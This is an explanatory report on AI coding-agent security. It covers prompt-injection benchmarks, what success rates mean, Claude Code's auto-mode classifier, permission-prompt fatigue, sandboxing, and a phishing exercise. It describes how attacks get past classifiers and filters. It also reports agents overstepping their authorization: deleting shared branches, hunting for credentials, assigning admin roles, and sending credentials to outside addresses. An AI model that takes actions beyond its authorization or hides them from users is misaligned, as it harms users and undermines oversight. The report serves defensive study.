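Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or leaked data. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each faced 720 attacks in this mode, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded in Codex's similar Auto-review mode and 19.03% succeeded with full access.

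The second result is from Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, and many people download skills that strangers wrote. The researchers took 471 real attack commands and had six language models write a harmless-sounding description of each, producing 2,826 malicious skill files. They asked an agent to build a simple web app in a project that contained one of the files. They counted 95.5 to 96.1% of runs with Google's Gemini CLI as exploited, and 71.6 to 74.0% of runs with Alibaba's Qwen Code. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote of three AI judges, and the higher one adds clear cases that the vote missed.

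### Data, add-ons and assignments

Trajectory Labs planted its instructions in material the agent read during a task, such as web pages. Developers train models to distrust instructions there, since the user didn't write them. A skill file, by contrast, is meant to give the agent instructions, and the request in Yang and colleagues' test told the agent to look at the available skills. An agent that ignored every instruction in a skill file would be safe from this attack but couldn't use skills. The agent therefore has to pick out the bad instruction from the legitimate ones, which is much harder than distrusting them all.

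The two agents explicitly recognized the threat in only 1.99% of all runs. When Qwen Code didn't agree to run the command, it had usually either overlooked the command or mentioned it and moved on, so its lower rate is only partly a sign of caution.

The task given to an agent can also contain planted instructions. Vaughan (2026) describes IssueTrojanBench, a July benchmark that puts malicious requests into issues, the bug reports and feature requests that programmers give to an agent. In 4,176 runs with Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard. That figure pools the three agents, whose individual results may have differed widely. If each had a third of the runs, all three might have failed about two-thirds of the time, or two might have failed almost always and the third almost never.

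A prompt the user pastes in is also an assignment, and Claude nearly always carried out such a prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise. The zero in Trajectory Labs' test is therefore evidence about instructions in data and doesn't extend to skills, issues or pasted prompts. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies treat outside skill files like unverified programs and review them before an agent loads them.

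### What counts as a success

The skill-file study counted a run as exploited if the agent declared that it would run the command. The researchers confirmed that the command ran in only one of 5,629 runs. They attribute this to their setup, which stopped each agent after 120 seconds and restricted what it could change. Their explanation is plausible because the agents had automatic approval for every action, but the study therefore measured how often agents agree to an attack, not how often the attack works.

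It was hard to judge even whether an agent had agreed to run the planted command. One of the three AI judges would have put Qwen Code's rate at 22.4% and another at 94.8%, because the agent often mentioned the command without clearly committing to it. One of the researchers then labeled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the judges' votes, and those labels led to an estimate of 70.9%. The published range is close to that estimate, though the estimate rests on one person's reading.

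Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, used a stricter definition of success in a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, so its success rate would have been nearly twice as high if hiding the action had not been required.

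### The model or the safeguard?

A success rate measures a model together with its safeguards. Trajectory Labs also ran the Claude models with permission checks off and no added safeguards, and the average success rate was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could then have prevented at most two attacks, which is too few to distinguish from chance. In Codex, 137 attacks succeeded with full access and 42 with Auto-review, so that safeguard made a large difference.

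Claude's lead over Codex in this test therefore came almost entirely from the models. The attacks were too weak against them to show what auto mode adds. Its effect is clearer in a browser test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, where attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.08% with auto mode. Attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, far more often than in Trajectory Labs' test, although the two tests have the same general aim.

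### Attacks tuned on another model

Trajectory Labs' attackers had tuned their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models in the results. This could affect the comparison in either direction.

Attacks that beat a strong model tend to work on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues tried the 44 attacks in their collection that had broken Opus 4.5 on the other models, where 44 to 81% succeeded. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. This suggests that attacks tuned on Opus 4.7 are a demanding test for any company's model.

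On the other hand, Anthropic knew Opus 4.7's weaknesses when it trained the later models and could have repaired them, an advantage OpenAI didn't have. Anthropic notes that models usually do worse on attacks written against them than on attacks written against other models, and it now leaves the targeted models out of its comparisons on Gray Swan's benchmark. In Trajectory Labs' test, nobody had tuned an attack on the three Claude models or on auto mode, but a real attacker can subscribe to Claude Code and practice.

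In Anthropic's September results for Fable 5.1, an attacker trained through practice succeeded far more often than a fixed set of attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which replays attacks from its competitions, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, the lowest rate of any model listed. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then ran it on Fable 5.1 with 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A filter that scans incoming text for planted instructions cut the success rate to 2.05% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios.

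That attacker had advantages most real attackers lack. It had practiced on the same scenarios used in the test, where nobody would have noticed or blocked it after its first fifty failures. Still, a company that saw only the 0.1% figure might conclude that planted instructions were no longer a serious problem for its programmers.

An agent can also have an attack success rate of zero in one test and still be vulnerable to an attack outside it. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a demonstration in which planted text led Claude Code in auto mode (including with Sonnet 5) and Codex in Auto-review to run an attacker's code. The demonstration doesn't provide a success rate, but it shows that the true rate is not zero for every kind of attack.

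### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. Anthropic reports that on an older Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time, while an attacker who had 100 attempts and could learn from each failure succeeded 5 to 6% of the time.

If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that failures cluster in scenarios that resist almost every attempt, where trying again adds little to the chance of success.

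However, rounding could account for the whole gap. A rate of "roughly 0.1%" might be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would put the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts between 4.9% and 13.9%. A true rate of 0.055% would produce almost exactly the measured result even if the attempts were independent.

Larger success rates settle the question because rounding hardly affects them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one, ten and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, and the Opus 5 system card does the same for GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer benchmark.

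| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |

After 100 attempts, attackers still had not broken Opus 4.5 in more than a third of scenarios, whereas independent attempts would have succeeded in nearly all of them. To see how this can happen, suppose 5% of scenarios have a weakness that each attempt finds 2% of the time, and the other 95% have none. One attempt at a random scenario then succeeds 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has broken 4.3% of them, and after 1,000, only about 5%. Independent attempts with the same 0.1% success rate would have broken 63% by then.

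This is good for most companies in the example but bad for the few that have the weakness. Each of those few faces an 87% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed, and it cannot tell from the published average of 0.1% that it has the weakness.

Success rates may also depend on the kind of interface. VentureBeat compares two results from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With added safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. A company that uses one model both to write code and to operate a browser needs a separate rate for each use.

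### What zero out of 720 rules out

Like a run of tasks without an error, a test in which no attack succeeds only sets an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate were 0.1%, 720 independent attempts would still all fail about half the time. When all 720 fail, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level is about 0.4%.

But Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 scenarios ten times each. A model that resists a planted instruction once will probably resist it the next nine times, so the repetitions may add little. If only the scenarios are independent, the test contains 72 observations and the upper limit rises to about 4%. The right limit is somewhere between the figures for 72 and 720 observations. Nobody can calculate it from these results, because no planted instruction succeeded and so they don't show how much repetitions of a scenario would vary.

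The 42 successes against Codex's Auto-review might come from five scenarios in which almost every attempt succeeded, or from 42 scenarios in which attempts succeeded only once each. OpenAI could perhaps fix five consistent weaknesses quickly, while scattered successes would suggest a more general weakness. The percentage of successful attempts is the same in both cases, so it helps to also know the percentage of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Anthropic gives both figures for its own coding and browser tests.

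Even the 4% limit applies only to new scenarios of the same kind, with attacks prepared in the same way. Repeating the test more times would lower the limit, but it would be no better a guide to the success rate of an attacker who tunes an attack against auto mode itself.

### Who paid

Anthropic paid for Trajectory Labs' test and published it in an announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers. It had an interest in a result that favored its product over OpenAI's. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, both of which reduce the risk of bias. Anthropic also discloses that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, which could change the result, and that the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. Tuning on Opus 4.7 is a bigger concern than the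 payment, because it could have favored the later Claude models even if everyone involved acted honestly.

The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, some of them rivals, sponsored Gray Swan's competition, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Yang and colleagues had no agent to sell. They tested the two agents that Transurban, a toll-road operator that worked with them on the study, made available to its staff. Testing those two answers Transurban's question well, but it leaves out Claude Code and Codex, so the study's figures can't confirm or refute Anthropic's.

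### Using a published rate

These figures are most reliable for comparisons within one test, where the attacks and the definition of success stay the same. Comparing rates from different tests can be badly misleading. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has an attack success rate of 0.5% in Gray Swan's competition, which counted every attempt, including people's first experiments. Its rate is 2.5% on a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and 4.7% on the benchmark The Decoder describes, which uses strong attacks.

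The rate reported under a model's name can also change between tests. In July, Anthropic reported that 15 attempts on Gray Swan's newer benchmark would succeed against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. In September, with nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks, the figure was 4.8%. On the 40 coding scenarios, Opus 5's rate per attempt rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, while Sonnet 5's stayed at about 0.3%. Part of the rise may be because Anthropic's misuse filters could pass some requests in the September tests to the older Opus 4.8, which had done much worse in July.

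These rates don't measure how often an attack will reach a company's agents. Yang and colleagues cite a study that checked 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. A company that installed 50 such skills at random would have about a 7.7% chance of picking at least one malicious skill. If its agent complied 96% of the time, the chance of a successful attack would be 7.4%, and at 72% it would be 5.6%. Switching to the more resistant agent would therefore cut the risk by about a quarter, while a review that caught nine of every ten malicious skills would cut it by about 90%. Companies don't choose skills at random, but the calculation shows why the success rate alone is a poor basis for a decision.

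Anthropic points out that email makes it easy to repeat an attack, since an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. In practice, when a thousand assistants run the same model on the same text, the attack will tend to succeed or fail on all of them together. Most such campaigns would then achieve nothing, and a rare one would hijack a large share of the assistants at once. The expected number of hijacked assistants is one whether or not the outcomes are independent, but a company would find it much harder to recover from a mass hijacking than from a single one.

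A success rate also doesn't measure how much damage an attack could do, which depends on the agent's access. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use, and recommend designs that restrict what untrusted text can influence, such as CaMeL. A company can get a more relevant rate by testing its own agent, with its own tools and permissions, on copies of its systems, and repeating the test whenever the model or its safeguards change.

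## Permission prompts in Claude Code: human approval against an automatic check

An agent working for an honest user sometimes tries to do something the user wouldn't want, and a person or a program has to stop it before the command runs. Claude Code's auto mode mainly addresses this problem, though it is also a defense against planted instructions.

Until August 2026, users had to approve Claude Code's actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that every file write and shell command produced a permission prompt. This method needs no setup, and the user knows best what the task is for, but it only works if the user reads the prompts.

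### How approval wears out

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. A perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of prompts if 97 of every 100 requested commands were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The rise could mean that newer models request fewer harmful commands.

How users avoid prompts is better evidence that approving them wears people down. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, since a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

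Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users also reject plans to ask for changes, so many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with danger. Still, users clearly read some requests and disagree with them. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, while most permission prompts show a raw command on one line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that this form provides the least information.

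*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Some have apparently stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That can work when an agent goes wrong slowly, but it wouldn't have stopped PocketOS's nine-second deletion.

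Evidence from outside Anthropic is similar. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so better agents probably don't explain it. But reviewing finished code is a different task from approving a command, and neither finding shows how many dangerous commands people approve.

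### A dangerous command among the prompts

To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behavior the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

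The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, a second AI model that judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue is only part of the explanation, and shorter sessions alone would have helped little. Testers may not have read the prompts, or may have read them without understanding the commands.

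Having both a person and the classifier check each command would also have helped little, because the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved. Together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so developers working on their own production database would presumably be more careful. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a narrow escape. The drop from 17% to 5% may be partly because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the planted command.

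Anthropic was also testing its own product, on clearly dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without knowing the share of harmless actions the classifier blocks. But real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. Some careful developers might, and Anthropic wrote in March that for a person who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

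### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when a person uses them in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

Auto mode applies the user's own rules first, so a company can forbid certain commands or always require a prompt for them. It suspends the broadest permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder go ahead without the classifier. Anthropic reasons that users can review such edits through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

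The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, which saves the time and money of running the second.

As Anthropic described the design in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. Those instructions can still reach the agent, for which Anthropic has a separate filter.

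When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and either looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. A user can lift many blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval has to be specific. To allow a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of a project's code, the user has to name the branch, not just say "you can force-push".

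### What the user authorized

Incidents in Anthropic's internal log of overeager actions show why the classifier needs such rules. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another agent ran into a login error and searched settings and configuration files for other tokens, as PocketOS's agent later did. In the "cancel my job" case, also in the log, the agent guessed which job the user meant.

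Any of these actions might have been what the user wanted. Some people who ask for a cleanup want the shared branches deleted, and the job with the closest name may be the right one. The command is the same whether or not the user would approve it, so a filter that only recognizes dangerous commands can't determine whether the user would approve. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

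In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In one, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but hadn't mentioned a force-push. In another, the user had earlier approved a similar action.

Deciding whether to block a command is easier when the request is narrow. An Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the command clearly went beyond the request. It also stopped Claude from ending processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs, and from making deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

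### Misses and wrongful blocks

In March, Anthropic published error rates for two sets of real actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. For the imaginary agent that takes 2,000 actions a week, the full classifier would wrongly block eight, while the first stage alone would wrongly block 170, which might well lead users to switch the check off.

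The automatic check missed nine of the 52 overeager actions, or 17%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If an agent attempted ten overeager actions in a year, the check would miss about one to three of them on average.

The sample also excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, because an employee had denied each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it afterwards. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to recognize, its real miss rate is higher. But Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, including the model it normally runs on, so the current version may do better.

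In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, the software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions included a block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but Gusto could have got the same figure even if none of the actions were dangerous. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one block. A Gusto engineer's statement that the blocks he encountered made sense is better evidence, but it comes from only one person.

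### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged and whose account holders had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

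Users chose the mode themselves, so this wasn't a randomized test. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will more often involve systems where serious harm is possible. The comparison could also be unfair to auto mode, because its sessions run longer without interruption and give the agent more opportunities to do damage.

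The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flags. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 24 sessions in each mode involve serious harm. The system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The rates are then 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. A randomized test would assign the mode by chance and count the harm in all sessions, whether flagged or not.

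### A stress test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode in April, with much worse results. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as deleting old branches or cancelling stale jobs. The requests were honest but often vague, and the things the user was allowed to change were alongside similar ones that belonged to other people or to another environment. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the benchmark's answer key allowed. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

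Ji and colleagues caution against comparing the 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's sample came from ordinary work in which an agent sometimes went too far, whereas the researchers designed their requests to make the limits hard to judge. The 81% also includes 51 edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Some of those files recorded the state of jobs and stored data in this test, so editing them could have consequences. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it did examine, or 70%, so the exemption for file edits explains only a small part of the difference. It also blocked 22 of 69 authorized actions.

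Auto mode made little difference to the final results either. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of three agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The automatic checks approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Claude Code's rate is based on only 24 actions, 13 of which the check approved. When the researchers submitted the same 24 again, it approved 10 in one round and 16 in another.

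Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files connected with a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention ownership. No classifier could have known the rule, though a cautious one could have blocked the action because the limits were unclear. Human approval has an advantage here because the person who wrote the request would have known what they meant.

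### One sentence about scope

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could affect, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Agent | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
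| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although changes to a filter usually reduce one and increase the other. The agents also behaved better, attempting no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the added sentence. However, the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, which made them complete and correct, whereas a real user may not think of a limit until an agent has crossed it.

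A company also can't rely on the agent to ask when a request is unclear. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents vague but harmless instructions with approvals switched off. In the runs where an agent acted, it went beyond the intended target or scope 56 to 68% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Signs that the target was a shared or production system barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

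In Yang and colleagues' test, using a stronger model for the check didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell to one in 24, but only because the stronger model refused to judge any of the cases that reached the check's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

More information did help the checks when the request stated the scope. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in the output of an earlier command. In a common test procedure with several models, the checks missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without access to that output and 4% with it. But attackers also plant instructions in tool output, so Anthropic withholds it from the classifier. In one narrow case, when a command could discard a project's unsaved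 changes, Claude Code first looks up those changes itself and gives the result to the classifier. A similar lookup of a job's owner might have settled the "cancel my job" case without exposing the classifier to everything the agent had read.

### Where human approval still helps

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500. An automatic check can save that attention for the few actions where a mistake would do serious damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, as Kunsman does. Even rare prompts have to be informative, because the testers approved many dangerous commands early in their sessions. A user is much more likely to spot a mistake in a prompt that reads "cancel three jobs, one of them Anna's" than in one that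 lists three job numbers.

To rule out an action entirely, a company needs a firmer control than approval. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but it rereads that instruction from the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings, since it applies in every mode. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use such rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. But a deny rule for a shell command works only if it matches the command, and Anthropic warns that a feature called Code Mode lets Claude run commands in forms the rules don't match. If the agent's credentials don't permit a deletion, it will fail however the agent writes the command.

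## How Anthropic contains Claude, and two ways data still got out

A credential that doesn't permit deletion is one way to contain an agent. Anthropic also limits which files Claude can open and which internet addresses it can contact, with a different design in each of its three main products. The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code has a sandbox that the user's own operating system enforces. Cowork, an agent for general office work, began with a virtual machine on the user's desktop computer. Anthropic matched the designs to the users. A developer can often judge a shell command, but most office workers can't, so Cowork needed a boundary that didn't depend on anyone approving commands.

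### claude.ai: a temporary container

A container is a closed-off part of a computer where programs can access only their own files and processes. In claude.ai, Claude can read and change the files in its container, including copies of whatever the user uploads, but it can't reach the user's computer. The container's files disappear when the session ends. A program called gVisor stands between the container and the kernel of Anthropic's server, which makes it harder for code to break out.

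The user's passwords, keys and the originals of any uploaded files stay on the user's computer, so a mistake can ruin only the copies. Anthropic's main concern with this design was protecting its own servers and keeping each customer's data separate.

In autumn 2025, some plans let the container contact a few outside addresses by default. *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* (Underhill, 2025) describes a setting called "Package managers only", meant for downloading software components that code often needs. The short list of approved domains also included Anthropic's own.

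The drawback of the container is that Claude can't work with the databases and programs on a developer's machine, and the user has to move files in and out. The container also doesn't limit what Claude does through connectors, which link it to services such as email.

### Claude Code: a sandbox on the developer's computer

Claude Code works on the developer's own files with the developer's own programs, so a container with no access to the computer would make it much less useful. Its sandbox instead uses features of macOS and Linux to block certain actions. With the sandbox on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can't contact any domain until someone allows it.

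Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The remaining prompts would mostly concern actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, so they deserve more attention than the average prompt did before. The figure doesn't measure harm, and it comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose projects may need more or fewer exceptions than other companies' do.

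The sandbox leaves several gaps unless someone changes the settings. According to Anthropic, it is off by default. Even when it is on, commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude's file and web tools follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points.

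A user can block a credential or mask it. With masking, a command receives only a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real key when a request goes to an approved address. This protects the key from theft but not from misuse. If PocketOS's token had been masked and Railway's domain approved for it, the agent could still have deleted the database. The web version of Claude Code also restricts how the agent can use a Git credential. It keeps the real credential outside the sandbox, and a proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch before adding it.

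Some common tools don't work in the sandbox, including Docker, which runs containers, and most programs that connect to databases. The user can exempt such a tool, but it then runs with the user's full access. When a command fails, Claude may also ask to retry it outside the sandbox. A company can forbid these retries. It should also set Claude Code not to start if the sandbox can't, because the default is to run commands unprotected.

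### Cowork: a virtual machine, then the cloud

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cowork's virtual machine could originally access only two folders on the user's computer, one that the user had chosen and one that held Claude's settings. Credentials stayed in the computer's keychain, its protected store for passwords. The virtual machine received only a limited token for the session, which Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's own access.

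Users could make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. An agent could still ruin files in a writable folder, and even where deletion was banned, it could presumably overwrite a file with the wrong contents. Anthropic also warns designers to follow any link to its real location before checking whether the agent may access that location, since a link in a permitted folder can lead outside that folder. The folder in which an agent deleted 48,000 files by mistake contained 614 links of this kind.

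At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and if the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some had to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic says moving the loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits what the code can do. But Claude's file and web tools now run outside the virtual machine and depend on permission checks in the application.

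Anthropic changed the design again in July 2026, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). Sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, although companies on the Enterprise plan have to switch this on. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a new sandbox for each session, with tokens that expire within hours. Connector tokens never enter the sandbox. All traffic from the sandbox passes through a proxy that code inside can't change, and the sandbox can't reach the company's internal network.

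Cloud sessions are less convenient in some ways. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that Claude can reach local files only while the desktop app is open, and that working files Claude hasn't given the user are lost when the session ends. Any local file Claude opens also goes to Anthropic's servers, which some companies won't accept.

Running Claude in the cloud doesn't limit what it can do with access the user has granted. An agent with permission to send email can do so from a server as easily as from a laptop. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* adds that the network rules don't cover web searches, web pages that Claude fetches, or MCP tools. No sandbox applies when Claude controls the user's screen. In every approval mode, Cowork still asks the user before permanently deleting a file.

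### The employee who pasted a prompt

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, an employee ran a prompt from a colleague's email, and Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repetitions. With so few repetitions, Claude's true compliance rate for that prompt could be as low as about 80%, but an attacker would need only one success.

Auto mode and similar checks can catch an instruction planted in a web page, because the user's messages don't mention the action it leads to. In the exercise, the user's message contained the instruction, so the action matched the request. A check that was better at judging what the user had asked for would only be more likely to treat the transfer as authorized. A filter that scans web pages and files for planted instructions wouldn't help either, since the text came from the user.

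A limit on file access would have stopped the theft by making the credentials unreadable, whatever the employee had pasted. Egress control would have stopped it one step later, when Claude tried to contact the outside address. Each limit can also protect data when the other can't. For example, if a task needs the cloud credentials, the company can't hide them from every command, but it can still restrict where data may go.

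Turning on today's Claude Code sandbox might not be enough. By default, a command could still read the credentials. Connecting to the outside address would then trigger a request for approval, and an employee who trusted the colleague's email might well approve it. In auto mode, the classifier would decide instead, and its input would include the instruction the employee pasted. A company that wants a firm limit has to block both commands and Claude's own file tools from reading the credential files, and make Claude Code refuse unlisted domains without asking.

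After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Any of those agents might have followed the prompt. Anthropic added a traceable string to the conversation so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### An approved domain and a stranger's account

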